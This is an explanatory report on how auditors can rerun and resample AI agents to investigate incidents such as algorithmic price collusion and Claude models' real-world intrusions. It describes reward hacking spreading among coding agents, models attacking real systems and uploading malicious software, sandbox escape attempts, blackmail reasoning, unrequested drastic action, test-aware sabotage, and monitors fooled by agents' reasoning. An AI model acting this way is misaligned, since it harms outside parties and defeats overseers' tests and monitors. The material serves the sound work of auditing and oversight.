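A rival fitted to field data can match the record exactly and still differ from the real rival in its off-path behavior. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked separately at rematchings between pairs that had converged to the same price. A stranger from such a pair is in effect a perfectly fitted rival, since it matches everything in a record of constant prices. If a rerun started at the shared price, neither seller would ever change its price, and the simulation would match the field every day. But averaged over all starting situations, the index for these rematchings was only 0.138. An auditor can learn as little from constant prices about the rival's off-path behavior as about the suspect's, so that part of a fitted rival's behavior comes from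 the assumptions in the auditor's model.

The problem is smaller if the record contains disturbances, such as a supplier's price rise or a rival's week of discounts, because the model then has real responses to fit. Some of it remains because a rival may respond differently to a small discount than to a large one.

Hand-written rivals work no better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso played all 2,048 sellers against nine scripted opponents, including some that punished price cuts and some that never reacted. The average index was 0.155. Averages against individual opponents ranged from 0.12, against one that always charged the Nash price, to 0.22, against one that always charged the monopoly price. An auditor who used only these nine scripts would have concluded that sellers with an index of 0.67 in their own market were close to competitive.

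### How much an agent loses with a stranger

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, had measured this effect before economists did. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a measure called joint-policy correlation. The researchers train several pairs of agents in identical conditions, changing only the seed. They then let every first player play with every second player and enter the scores in a square grid. The diagonal of the grid holds the scores of pairs that trained together, and every other cell holds the score of two strangers. The loss is

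(average score with training partner − average score with stranger) / average score with training partner

In a simple game of laser tag on a small map, the average was 30.44 with the training partner and 20.03 with a stranger, a loss of 34.2 percent (10.41 / 30.44). On a larger map, where each player saw less of the game, the loss reached 71.7 percent. Strangers had trained under the same conditions as partners, so none of the loss came from a worse opponent or a harder map.

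In another game the players only collected apples, and the loss was 0.3 percent. The paper attributes this small loss to the game requiring no coordination. As a rough guide, an auditor can use a substitute rival if the agent would carry out the suspected behavior in the same way whoever was present. Collusion and retaliation clearly depend on who is present.

The loss also depends on how the developer trained the agent. When the researchers trained each agent against a changing mixture of other policies instead of a single partner, the loss fell from 34.2 to 5.5 percent on the small map and from 71.7 to 15 percent on the larger one. A pricing agent trained against many different rivals should likewise behave more consistently with a new one. The developer's training records are therefore worth requesting even if the auditor doesn't plan to retrain anything, because they help her judge how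 far to trust a result with a substitute rival.

### High prices that survive a new rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained sellers that could observe only their own previous price. In some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs, these sellers still reached high prices, and rematching them barely changed the result. The researchers call this robust collusion and suggest that competitors might achieve it by agreeing on the general design of their software, with each firm then training its own copy alone.

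The result follows almost automatically from the restriction. Once learning is off, a seller that doesn't see its rival's price can't respond to anything the rival does, so changing the rival makes no difference. The seller also can't punish a price cut, so it isn't colluding by Harrington's definition. An auditor who finds high prices against every rival she tries may therefore have found an agent that ignores its competitors.

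Rivals' costs matter, as well as which rivals the agent meets. When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired ordinary sellers with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners, the collusion index dropped by 72 percent on average. They kept the available profits the same at every cost level, so the drop didn't come from a less profitable market. A simulated rival therefore needs the real rival's costs, which are among the hardest numbers to get from public data.

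Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that policies can collude with rivals they did not train with. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by how well each did with its training partner and how well it held up against a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against it. Some of the policies that colluded with their partners were easy to exploit, while others held up. Luo and colleagues then paired policies that had not trained together, let them keep learning for 10,000 rounds at various speeds, and looked for an equilibrium, a combination of policy type and learning speed from which neither firm would gain by switching.

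With equal costs of 1, one such equilibrium had a collusion index of about 0.7 and another about 0.5, again measured by profit. With costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion didn't persist, because the seller with the lower cost did better by competing. So whether collusion collapses after rematching depends on whether the sellers are still learning, which kinds of policy are paired, and whether the sellers' costs are similar.

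Policies that had trained together passed 0.8 with little or no further learning, as did untrained policies that began from identical random tables. Luo and colleagues suggest that this speed could help reveal prior coordination, which is a promising idea for an auditor who has both agents. If the agents price high together from their first simulated rounds, but each needs months to do so with an unfamiliar rival, they probably share some history. That history may be innocent, since two firms can buy the same product from the same vendor without knowing it.

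The rival's learning settings deserve as much care as its policy. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let each of two firms choose its seller's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor from 1,000 combinations, and simulated all one million pairings. When each firm chose its best settings given the other's choice, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. In every highly collusive pairing, the two sellers had different settings. An auditor who didn't know the rival's settings and copied the suspect's would therefore have missed all of these pairings.

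Carissimo and colleagues conclude that algorithms collude strongly only if somebody sets them up jointly, whereas Luo and colleagues found substantial collusion between firms that each chose selfishly. The experiments differ enough to explain this. Carissimo and colleagues' sellers started untrained, never stopped exploring and competed in a market where the cheaper seller took every customer. Luo and colleagues' sellers were already trained and kept some customers even when undercut. Luo and colleagues' setup seems closer to reality for commercial software, but neither experiment shows what two particular agents would do.

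### Agents that read each other's work

Anyone whose words a language-model agent reads can influence it, so in a rerun its "rivals" include teammates and strangers who leave it messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this influence by controlling what each agent saw. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

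When agents running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. An auditor who reran one of the team agents alone would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

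Other agents influence some models more than others. A single accepted cheat in the file raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

One of Vaid's comparisons suggests that hand-written rivals may influence an agent less than real ones do. When a real agent had written the cheat in the file, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 did when the experimenters had written it. If this holds more widely, reruns with scripted teammates will tend to make agents look better behaved than they were.

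The teammates explained only part of the cheating. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, with no teammate's code to look at, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. To attribute an agent's cheating to its teammates, an auditor has to change the teammates and keep the wording of the instructions the same.

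Honest teammates also affect whether an agent cheats. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when a teammate had also posted a warning in the team chat. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one permanent cheat in each network. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages won't apply to other work, but the experiments do show that a rerun can produce nearly opposite results depending on which teammates the auditor includes.

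In the Hugging Face incident, over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board around the start of the attack took part. The board may have drawn them in. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave anyway. Investigators can't separate these explanations using the transcripts. They could do so in a rerun by choosing at random which agents find the board and comparing those agents with the rest, much as Vaid did.

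### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes recent work on language-model sellers, which avoid these drawbacks and can start from written instructions. They don't need to learn their prices with a particular partner, so the explanation for the collapse after rematching may not apply to them, but the choice of rival still affects the outcome.

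Most experiments have pitted identical or nearly identical sellers against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models and prompts, update them at different times and have different information. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested four models and found that mixing them did not in itself reduce collusion, even though an agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than a stranger. The effect depended on which models were present. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, and markets with Claude were less collusive. An auditor who replaces an unavailable rival with whichever model is at hand could therefore bias the result in either direction.

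Naming the rival's model is not enough either, because instructions and history also change how it behaves. Luo and colleagues ran GPT5-mini and GPT5-nano as sellers for 50 rounds in a market with four prices. GPT5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever the rival did, while GPT5-mini's behavior differed between versions. One version had a history of games against a partner that copied its last move, plus a hint to predict its rival and respond accordingly. It kept trying high prices after long periods of competition and, with some rivals, restored them. Another version had a different history and no hint, and went back to the competitive price as soon as a rival undercut it.

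Luo and colleagues also tried to reproduce an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model sellers had colluded. The original models had become unavailable within two years, so they used newer models with similar prompts. Sellers with no history mostly did not collude. Because models can become unavailable this quickly, an investigator has good reason to ask the rival firm, as well as the suspect, to preserve its agent at the start of a case.

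### A procedure for the auditor

The auditor should start with the actual rival whenever she can get it. She should restore it as carefully as the suspected agent, to the same date and with its own memory, costs and instructions. If the two agents kept learning in the field, she should run them both with learning on and with it frozen. If she doesn't intervene, the restored pair should roughly reproduce the recorded prices. If it doesn't, something is missing, and she shouldn't rely much on tests that depend on the rival's reactions until she finds out what.

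The auditor should then repeat the test with other rivals, and list them before she sees any results. For the two-seller case, a useful list would include several fitted models that reproduce the record about equally well but respond differently to price cuts, a few agents from the rival vendor's other training runs if any exist, and one or two scripted sellers, such as one that always charges the Nash price. For language-model agents, the list should include a run with the agent alone and a run with the original messages. She should report the results side by side instead of averaging them, because if the agent scores 0.67 with one rival and 0.13 with another, the average describes neither market.

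| Where the suspected behavior appears | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| With the actual rival and nearly all the others | The agent behaves this way with a wide range of rivals; it may still be ignoring them |
| Only with the actual rival | The behavior belongs to this pairing; neither agent need behave this way elsewhere |
| With some fitted rivals but not others that match the record equally well | The auditor's model of the rival drives the result |
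| Only with rivals that do not match the record | The agent is capable of the behavior; the rerun is no evidence that it happened |

Auditors should plan for the case in the third row, because most of them will have to work without the actual rival. Suppose two fitted models of the rival both reproduce a year of prices to within a cent. In one, the rival matches price cuts, and the suspected agent returns to a high price after every disturbance. In the other, the rival reacts slowly, and the agent keeps undercutting it. The field data don't show which model is right, so the rerun is inconclusive. The auditor should state in advance how much the results must differ between fitted rivals to count as inconclusive. For example, she could count any difference larger than the one between repeated runs with the same rival. Without the actual rival, she can safely report only what holds for every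 rival that fits the record.

A firm under investigation has the opposite incentive. It could run its agent against a dozen unfamiliar rivals, show prices near the Nash level each time, and present this as proof that the agent competes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers would have passed that test, with an average index of 0.134, while customers in their original markets kept paying prices two thirds of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

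## Restarting the agent from its own history

Once the auditor has the right agent and rivals, she still has to decide where the rerun begins. This is easy for a seller in the standard pricing experiment, which stores only the last two prices, so the auditor can restore it to any of 225 situations. An agent built on a language model has much more to restore. Its context, all the text the model uses to choose its next word, includes its instructions, the messages and tool results it has received, and its own earlier reasoning. Any of these can affect what it does next.

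A copy with an empty context may therefore behave quite differently from the agent in the field. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) measured the difference for one of the company's own models, Claude Mythos 5. The model had spent many hours attacking real computer systems while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Researchers showed each tool result the model had received, by itself, to a fresh copy. The fresh copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1 percent. An auditor who tested only fresh copies would have concluded that Mythos 5 recognizes real systems.

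When a run outgrows the model's context window, the agent's software usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. An auditor who restored the full transcript, instead of the summary the model was working from, would restart the agent in a state it was never in. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which the model admitted this peaked at about 88 percent early in the run, fell to almost zero after the first compaction, and jumped to about 40 percent after the second.

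### Resampling step by step

Suppose a language-model agent sets prices for one of two sellers. In the morning, the rival's agent sends it a message suggesting that they avoid a price war, and in the afternoon it raises its price. An auditor wants to know whether the message caused the increase.

She first picks at least two restart points, one just before the price rise and one before the agent read the message, because it may have decided on the rise hours before it acted. If she is examining a whole year, she should choose the points by a rule fixed in advance, such as every price change above 5 percent, so that she doesn't select only dramatic cases. At each point she restores the context and lets the agent continue, say, 100 times. Suppose it raises its price in 62 of those runs. She then replaces the message with one about a late delivery, keeps everything else the same, and runs the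 agent another 100 times. If it now raises its price in only 20, the message accounts for a difference of 42 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

One transcript can't support this kind of conclusion, however frank the agent's reasoning looks. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning. Removing sentences in which the model said its survival came before ethics made almost no difference to the outcome, even though they look like confessions of motive. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had more effect.

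Deleting an idea from a history can be hard because the model may write much the same thing two sentences later, which makes the edit appear to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues removed an idea each time it reappeared and compared only the continuations in which it stayed absent. The sentences about survival were gone after one to four attempts, but important planning statements were harder to remove.

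A deleted message can also keep influencing the agent through what the agent wrote after reading it. In another experiment, the same researchers gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They selected 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, removed the hint, kept the first part of the model's reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An auditor who deletes the rival's message but keeps the agent's notes from the next few hours therefore leaves much of the message's influence in place. She has to restart the agent at the point where the message arrived and let it regenerate everything after that.

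Text that the auditor inserts into the agent's reasoning tends to have too little effect. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. When they wrote the sentences by hand or copied them from elsewhere, the blackmail rate hardly changed. When they had the model generate many candidates at that point and kept one with the right meaning, the rate fell by as much as 100 percent. A sentence the model would not have written is probably out of place in its reasoning, so the model ignores it or reasons around it. An auditor therefore learns little when a hand-written thought changes nothing. Edits to incoming messages are less prone to this problem, since the agent didn't write those messages.

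### How many continuations are enough

If an action has probability p in the restored situation, the chance that it never appears in n independent continuations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability of 1 percent and 300 continuations:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An auditor who sees no retaliation in 300 continuations can't rule out a true rate of about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would show none in 300 about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the highest rate that n continuations without retaliation can't rule out is about 3/n, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 continuations. Whether a 1 percent rate matters depends on how often the situation arises. An agent that meets it 10,000 times a year would retaliate about 100 times.

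Comparing versions of a history also takes many continuations. A hundred of each version are plenty to detect a fall in the rate of a behavior from 62 percent to 20 percent, but reliably detecting a fall from 10 percent to 5 percent takes over 400 of each.

Extra continuations don't make up for too few restart points. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at different moments, answers from the same moment were so similar that more of them would have added little precision. Similarly, 300 continuations from one Tuesday give a good estimate of what the agent would have done that day, but an auditor would learn more about its behavior over the year by running ten from each of 30 days.

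### The Claude incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), relied heavily on what the models had written about their surroundings. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It also reported, as a hopeful sign, that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognized a target as real.

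The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had found a fourth incident and scanned roughly 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. Four runs of one exercise had attacked the same company and were counted as one incident, so the four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Researchers resampled three of the incidents and left out the fourth, which involved an early version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

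They edited the tool results, the instructions or the model's reasoning, let the model continue for one or more turns, and had another model grade whether the continuation included the action in question. In the longer continuations, a Claude model simulated the tool results.

| Model and behavior counted | Change to the history | Share of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside the exercise | None, signs of a real system, or signs of a simulation | About 45% each |
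| Mythos 5 stops | No reminder of the task's limits | 0% |
| | Reminder in the latest message | 90% |
| | Reminder three turns earlier | 40% |
| Internal research model stops within 10 turns | None | 5.5% |
| | Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| | Neutral thought inserted | 14% |
| | Thought inserted that the target is real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 acts against the real company's site | None | 69% |
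| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | Operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. If the model did this because it believed everything was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have changed its behavior. The researchers restarted it from two early points, one while it was exploring and one just before it committed to the upload, and made the latest tool result look more real or more simulated. Just before the upload, signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often. When restarted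 during exploration, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74 to 89 percent of continuations, and the evidence again made no clear difference.

The model stopped uploading by the original route only when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. In 22 percent of those continuations, it still looked for a simulated way to upload. This is strong evidence against the July account, because the model's statements about reality changed a great deal while its actions didn't. It doesn't show that the model knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence of deliberate dishonesty, and the reminders in the table suggest momentum as another explanation. A clear statement of the task's limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came last, but only 40 percent of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed it.

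Opus 4.7 was almost the reverse case. It wrote openly that its target was a real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional one's, and attacked it anyway. More proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate of any action against the site from 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. The July record shows only that both models attacked real systems. Resampling shows that Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored evidence that its target was real.

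The percentages for Opus 4.7 match what 48 continuations per version would produce. If there were 48, the true rate under the operator's message could be as high as about 6 percent, even though the observed rate was zero. Anthropic reports most of its resampling results as percentages without counts, so readers can't do the same calculation for all of them.

The third case showed that the hopeful sign in the July account was probably luck. An internal research model had attacked an outside system, recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped. When the researchers restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 percent of continuations. The company's name had a small effect, since the model never stopped when the researchers made the name look fictitious.

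The auditor can't work out how long the attack would have lasted from a stopping rate of 5.5 percent over ten turns. If every further ten turns brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, half of all runs would have ended within about 120 turns. If the decisions were strongly linked, so that a run that continued once would tend to continue again, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but longer continuations would help it find out.

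An auditor also needs a neutral edit for comparison. Even when the inserted thought took no position on whether the target was real, the stopping rate was higher, at 14 percent instead of 5.5 percent. Without a neutral edit, the auditor might attribute an edit's whole effect to its meaning when part of it came from interrupting the model.

One edit tested the design of the exercise rather than the model's beliefs. The internal model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for it. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of the shutdown in every continuation. The model therefore persisted partly because it had no permitted way to stop, which the original transcript could not have established.

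### What the resampling leaves open

Anthropic is cautious about these methods because its edits and made-up tool results can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, which may have changed how the models behaved. The restarts also begin in the middle of a run, so the model may misbehave partly because its context already contains misbehavior. Starting there is appropriate if the auditor is asking what the agent would have done next, but the result doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave from a clean start.

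Grading is another source of error, since researchers could not check every continuation by hand. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between versions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. The agent's reasoning can also bias a grader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning. An auditor who uses a model as a grader should grade the actions both with and without the reasoning.

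Anthropic was also investigating its own models. It has agreed to let the evaluator METR examine the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

If the original model is unavailable, giving its history to a related model is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show what the original would have done. Anthropic had nine Claude models continue from each of three transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined the next step every time in the Mythos 5 transcript and almost never in the internal model's transcript. Anthropic warns that such results may not predict what these models would do on their own, because each was continuing actions that another model had taken. The replays are still useful for comparing models at one fixed moment.

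Every run in the Claude incidents involved a single agent, which made the histories much easier to restore. To resample two pricing agents that negotiate with each other, the auditor needs both contexts from the same moment, along with any message that one had sent and the other had not yet read. Otherwise, one agent restarts with a record of their dealings that is missing from the other's context. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, she would need the contexts of hundreds of agents and the message board they shared.

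Edits also become harder. If one agent has read a message and repeated it to three others, deleting the original leaves the information in four contexts. The auditor has to restart all the agents from a point before the information spread. Even separate runs can leave traces for one another. While attacking the company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created.

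### Agents that notice the test

To estimate how often models cause incidents like these from a clean start, Anthropic built simulated versions of them. A second model played the part of the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. The exercise could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent.

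The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. This makes the result hard to interpret. The models may have noticed signs of the simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a model had written them, in which case they might behave better in a real system. Or they may have used the claim as an excuse when they faced an impossible task. Mythos 5 had used the same excuse on the real internet, so an agent that causes harm only when it says its surroundings are fake is not necessarily safe in real ones.

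In these runs, the models seemed to treat a simulation as permission to misbehave, so noticing the test could make their behavior worse, rather than better as most discussion of test awareness assumes. An auditor who finds signs of awareness therefore can't assume that the true rate of bad behavior is higher than the rate she measured.

The choice of scenario also mattered. In a second set of simulations, which used coding tasks that no model could finish without testing the limits of its isolated environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had caused severe harm in only 27 percent of runs in the first set. A third simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack in simplified form. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent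 of runs. This is useful evidence about how such behavior can arise, but the simulation did not rerun the OpenAI agents involved in the incident.

A model can notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Opus 5 can distinguish tests from deployment when asked, although it rarely says so unprompted in more realistic tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness. To get something closer to an upper bound, they show a copy of the tested model one transcript from a simulated test and one from real use, and ask which looks more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time. When the test was an ordinary automated one, Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10 percent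 of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2 percent and GPT-5.5 1 percent.

They tried two ways of closing this gap. In the first, the model that simulates the surroundings drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the tested model criticizes them, and the most lifelike version is used in the test. This raised the figures to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6 percent for GPT-5.5. The second, for coding agents, runs the tested model inside the software such agents use in practice, with the real instructions and tool descriptions. On those tests, the figure rose from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2 to 3 percent for Opus 4.8. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but the best models could still nearly always identify the test.

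Greater realism can also remove the behavior the auditor wants to study. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. That combination never arose in the more lifelike tests, so the behavior disappeared. An auditor investigating a real incident should keep its odd features in the simulation, because one of them may have caused what happened.

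She also has an advantage over people who design tests from scratch. Her agent's history up to the restart point is a record of real use, and she can run the agent in its original software, so only her edit and whatever follows it are artificial. A rerun of a single decision with one altered price gives the agent far fewer clues that it is being tested than a simulated world that has to stay convincing for a thousand turns.

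### Screening and disciplining

A test can fail even if the agent has no understanding of its situation. In the Volkswagen scandal, people wrote the software that recognized an emissions test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and started to reject them months later. Nobody intended the deception in another case, where researchers evolving digital organisms tried to weed out those that replicated quickly. The researchers measured replication only in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

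*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what tests can achieve against an agent that does choose its behavior with the test in mind. Tests can screen, by exposing a bad agent before anyone relies on it, and they can discipline, by making a bad agent behave well in the field because it can't rule out that it is still being tested. In the paper's main model, both effects require that the agent can't distinguish tests from the field and doesn't remember earlier tests. A bad agent that always knows whether it is being tested will pass every test and then misbehave in the field.

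Kovařík and colleagues work through an example. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, rejects it if it sabotages any test, and otherwise uses it for 10,000 tasks. If a malicious assistant sabotaged a fixed 1 percent of its work, it would pass all the tests only about once in 23,000 attempts. But a strategic assistant chooses its rate of sabotage, q, to get the most out of being deployed. Suppose it gains 1 from each sabotaged task and nothing from honest work or from rejection. It then maximizes

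(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × q × 10,000

The assistant's best choice is q = 1/1,001. It then passes the tests about 37 percent of the time and, if it passes, sabotages about ten tasks. In this example, using 2,000 tests would reduce that number to about five, but the assistant would be no more likely to be caught because its chance of passing would stay at 37 percent.

Chen and colleagues reach a more favorable result because their bad agent dislikes behaving well. Suppose it gains 9 from a harmful action, loses 1 from a good one, and gets 0 if nobody deploys it. It won't behave well more than 90 percent of the time, because deployment would then be worth less to it than rejection. Its chance of passing 100 tests is about 1 in 100,000. The value of a long series of clean tests thus depends on how much the agent gives up by behaving well, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

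Suppose the agent never retaliates when it is rerun in simulation after the fact. It may be harmless, or it may be holding back in case someone is testing it. If it can't tell the rerun from deployment, an agent that holds back in the rerun presumably held back in deployment too, so the auditor's conclusion about the past year stands either way. But she should not extend that conclusion to a future in which the agent has reason to think that audits have ended.

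Small clues can upset this reasoning, and their effect depends on where they appear. If some tests are obvious but nothing in real use proves that it is real, a bad agent behaves well in the obvious tests and the auditor can still catch it in the others. It is more dangerous if real use often provides proof that no test contains, such as a payment that clears at a real bank, because the agent can behave perfectly until it sees that proof. Kovařík and colleagues point out that adding tests then achieves nothing. Chen and colleagues find that screening still works with partial clues, provided that everything the agent might see in the field also appears in tests. An auditor should therefore search the field record for the most convincing signs of reality and include them in her rerun.

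She should also vary the kind of situation, because a pricing agent that ignores small price cuts in every continuation could still punish large ones. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the theory to agents that face several scenarios. Such an agent may never misbehave in one scenario in order to get the chance to misbehave in another.

Even a perfect simulation of an agent that acts partly at random may reveal only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an investor, Alice, who can lend $100,000 to a software agent built by Bob. If the agent cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it cheats, she loses her money. On average she profits as long as it cooperates more than 83.3 percent of the time. If she can learn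 only how often it cooperates, Bob has reason to build an agent that cooperates just often enough to keep her lending. A regulator who announced that it would tolerate retaliation in up to 5 percent of continuations would likewise give software vendors reason to build agents that retaliate up to that limit.

### Checking whether awareness changed the result

The easiest check is to mark every continuation in which the agent writes that it may be in a test, and to report its behavior separately for those and the rest. A large difference is a warning, but it doesn't establish its cause. An agent inclined to break the rules may also look for reasons to call its surroundings fake, as Mythos 5 appears to have done.

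Changing the agent's belief about whether its setting is real is more informative. The auditor can run one version of the history with added evidence that the setting is real, one with added evidence that it is simulated, and one with a neutral addition of similar length. If the added evidence changes what the agent writes about its surroundings, but it still retaliates in about 40 percent of continuations under all three versions, its belief probably had little effect on whether it retaliated. If the rates are 10, 70 and 40 percent respectively, the auditor should report the whole range, because she can't be sure which belief the agent held when it was deployed.

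She can also adapt the sorting test of Ahlqvist and colleagues by giving fresh copies of the agent pairs of passages, one from the field and one from the rerun, and asking them which is which. The rerun passages should contain only what came after the restart, since the restored history is real and would make the rerun look more convincing than it is. If the copies choose correctly about half the time, the agent is unlikely to have noticed the test from that text.

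The best check is to rerun decisions whose outcome the auditor already knows, which doesn't rely on anything the agent says. Suppose the rival cut its price 200 times during the year and the agent retaliated 120 times, or 60 percent of the time. The auditor restarts the agent just before each of those 200 decisions, with its history unedited. If it retaliates in about 60 percent of the continuations, the restart itself has probably not changed its behavior. If it retaliates in only 30 percent, either the agent has noticed the test or she has restored it badly. Edited histories need a further check, because the edit is the text most likely to reveal the test. She can make a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a delivery date by a day, and confirm that the rate stays near 60 percent.

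## Training the agent again from scratch

Log replay, frozen simulation and resampling all need a saved copy of the agent. Sometimes no copy exists, for instance because the firm overwrote each day's version with the next. The auditor may then have only the learning program, its settings, and the data or simulated market used to train the agent. She can use these to train new agents and study how they behave.

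An investigator may want to train the agent again even if she has the original. A regulator deciding whether a vendor can go on selling a pricing program needs to know how often the program produces sellers that collude, and she can't learn that from one saved seller.

An agent that kept learning after deployment is the hardest to retrain, because every sale it learned from was part of its training. The auditor has to simulate the rival and the customers for the whole period, and an early error in either simulation can lead the new agent to learn different behavior. If she has an old copy of a Q-learning seller and a complete log, she should recompute its Q-table from these instead. An outside auditor can rarely afford to repeat a language model's whole training, so in practice she would ask the developer to repeat only the last stage, starting from a saved intermediate version.

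### Why training runs differ

Training involves chance in several ways. A neural network starts from random weights, and a seller that explores tries random prices. The order of the seller's experiences also affects what it learns, because each update builds on earlier ones. Suppose a Q-learning seller tries undercutting late in training, in a round when its rival happens to pick a very low price. The seller earns little and lowers its estimate of the value of undercutting. Random prices are rare by then, so it may not undercut again for a long time.

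A seed fixes all these draws if the software and hardware repeat their calculations exactly. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a simulator for training robots, compares five training runs that shared a seed with five that used different seeds, all on the same hardware. The learning curves coincided for the runs that shared a seed and spread widely for the others. An auditor with both the seed and the training recipe may therefore be able to rebuild the lost agent itself, which is far better evidence than a new agent.

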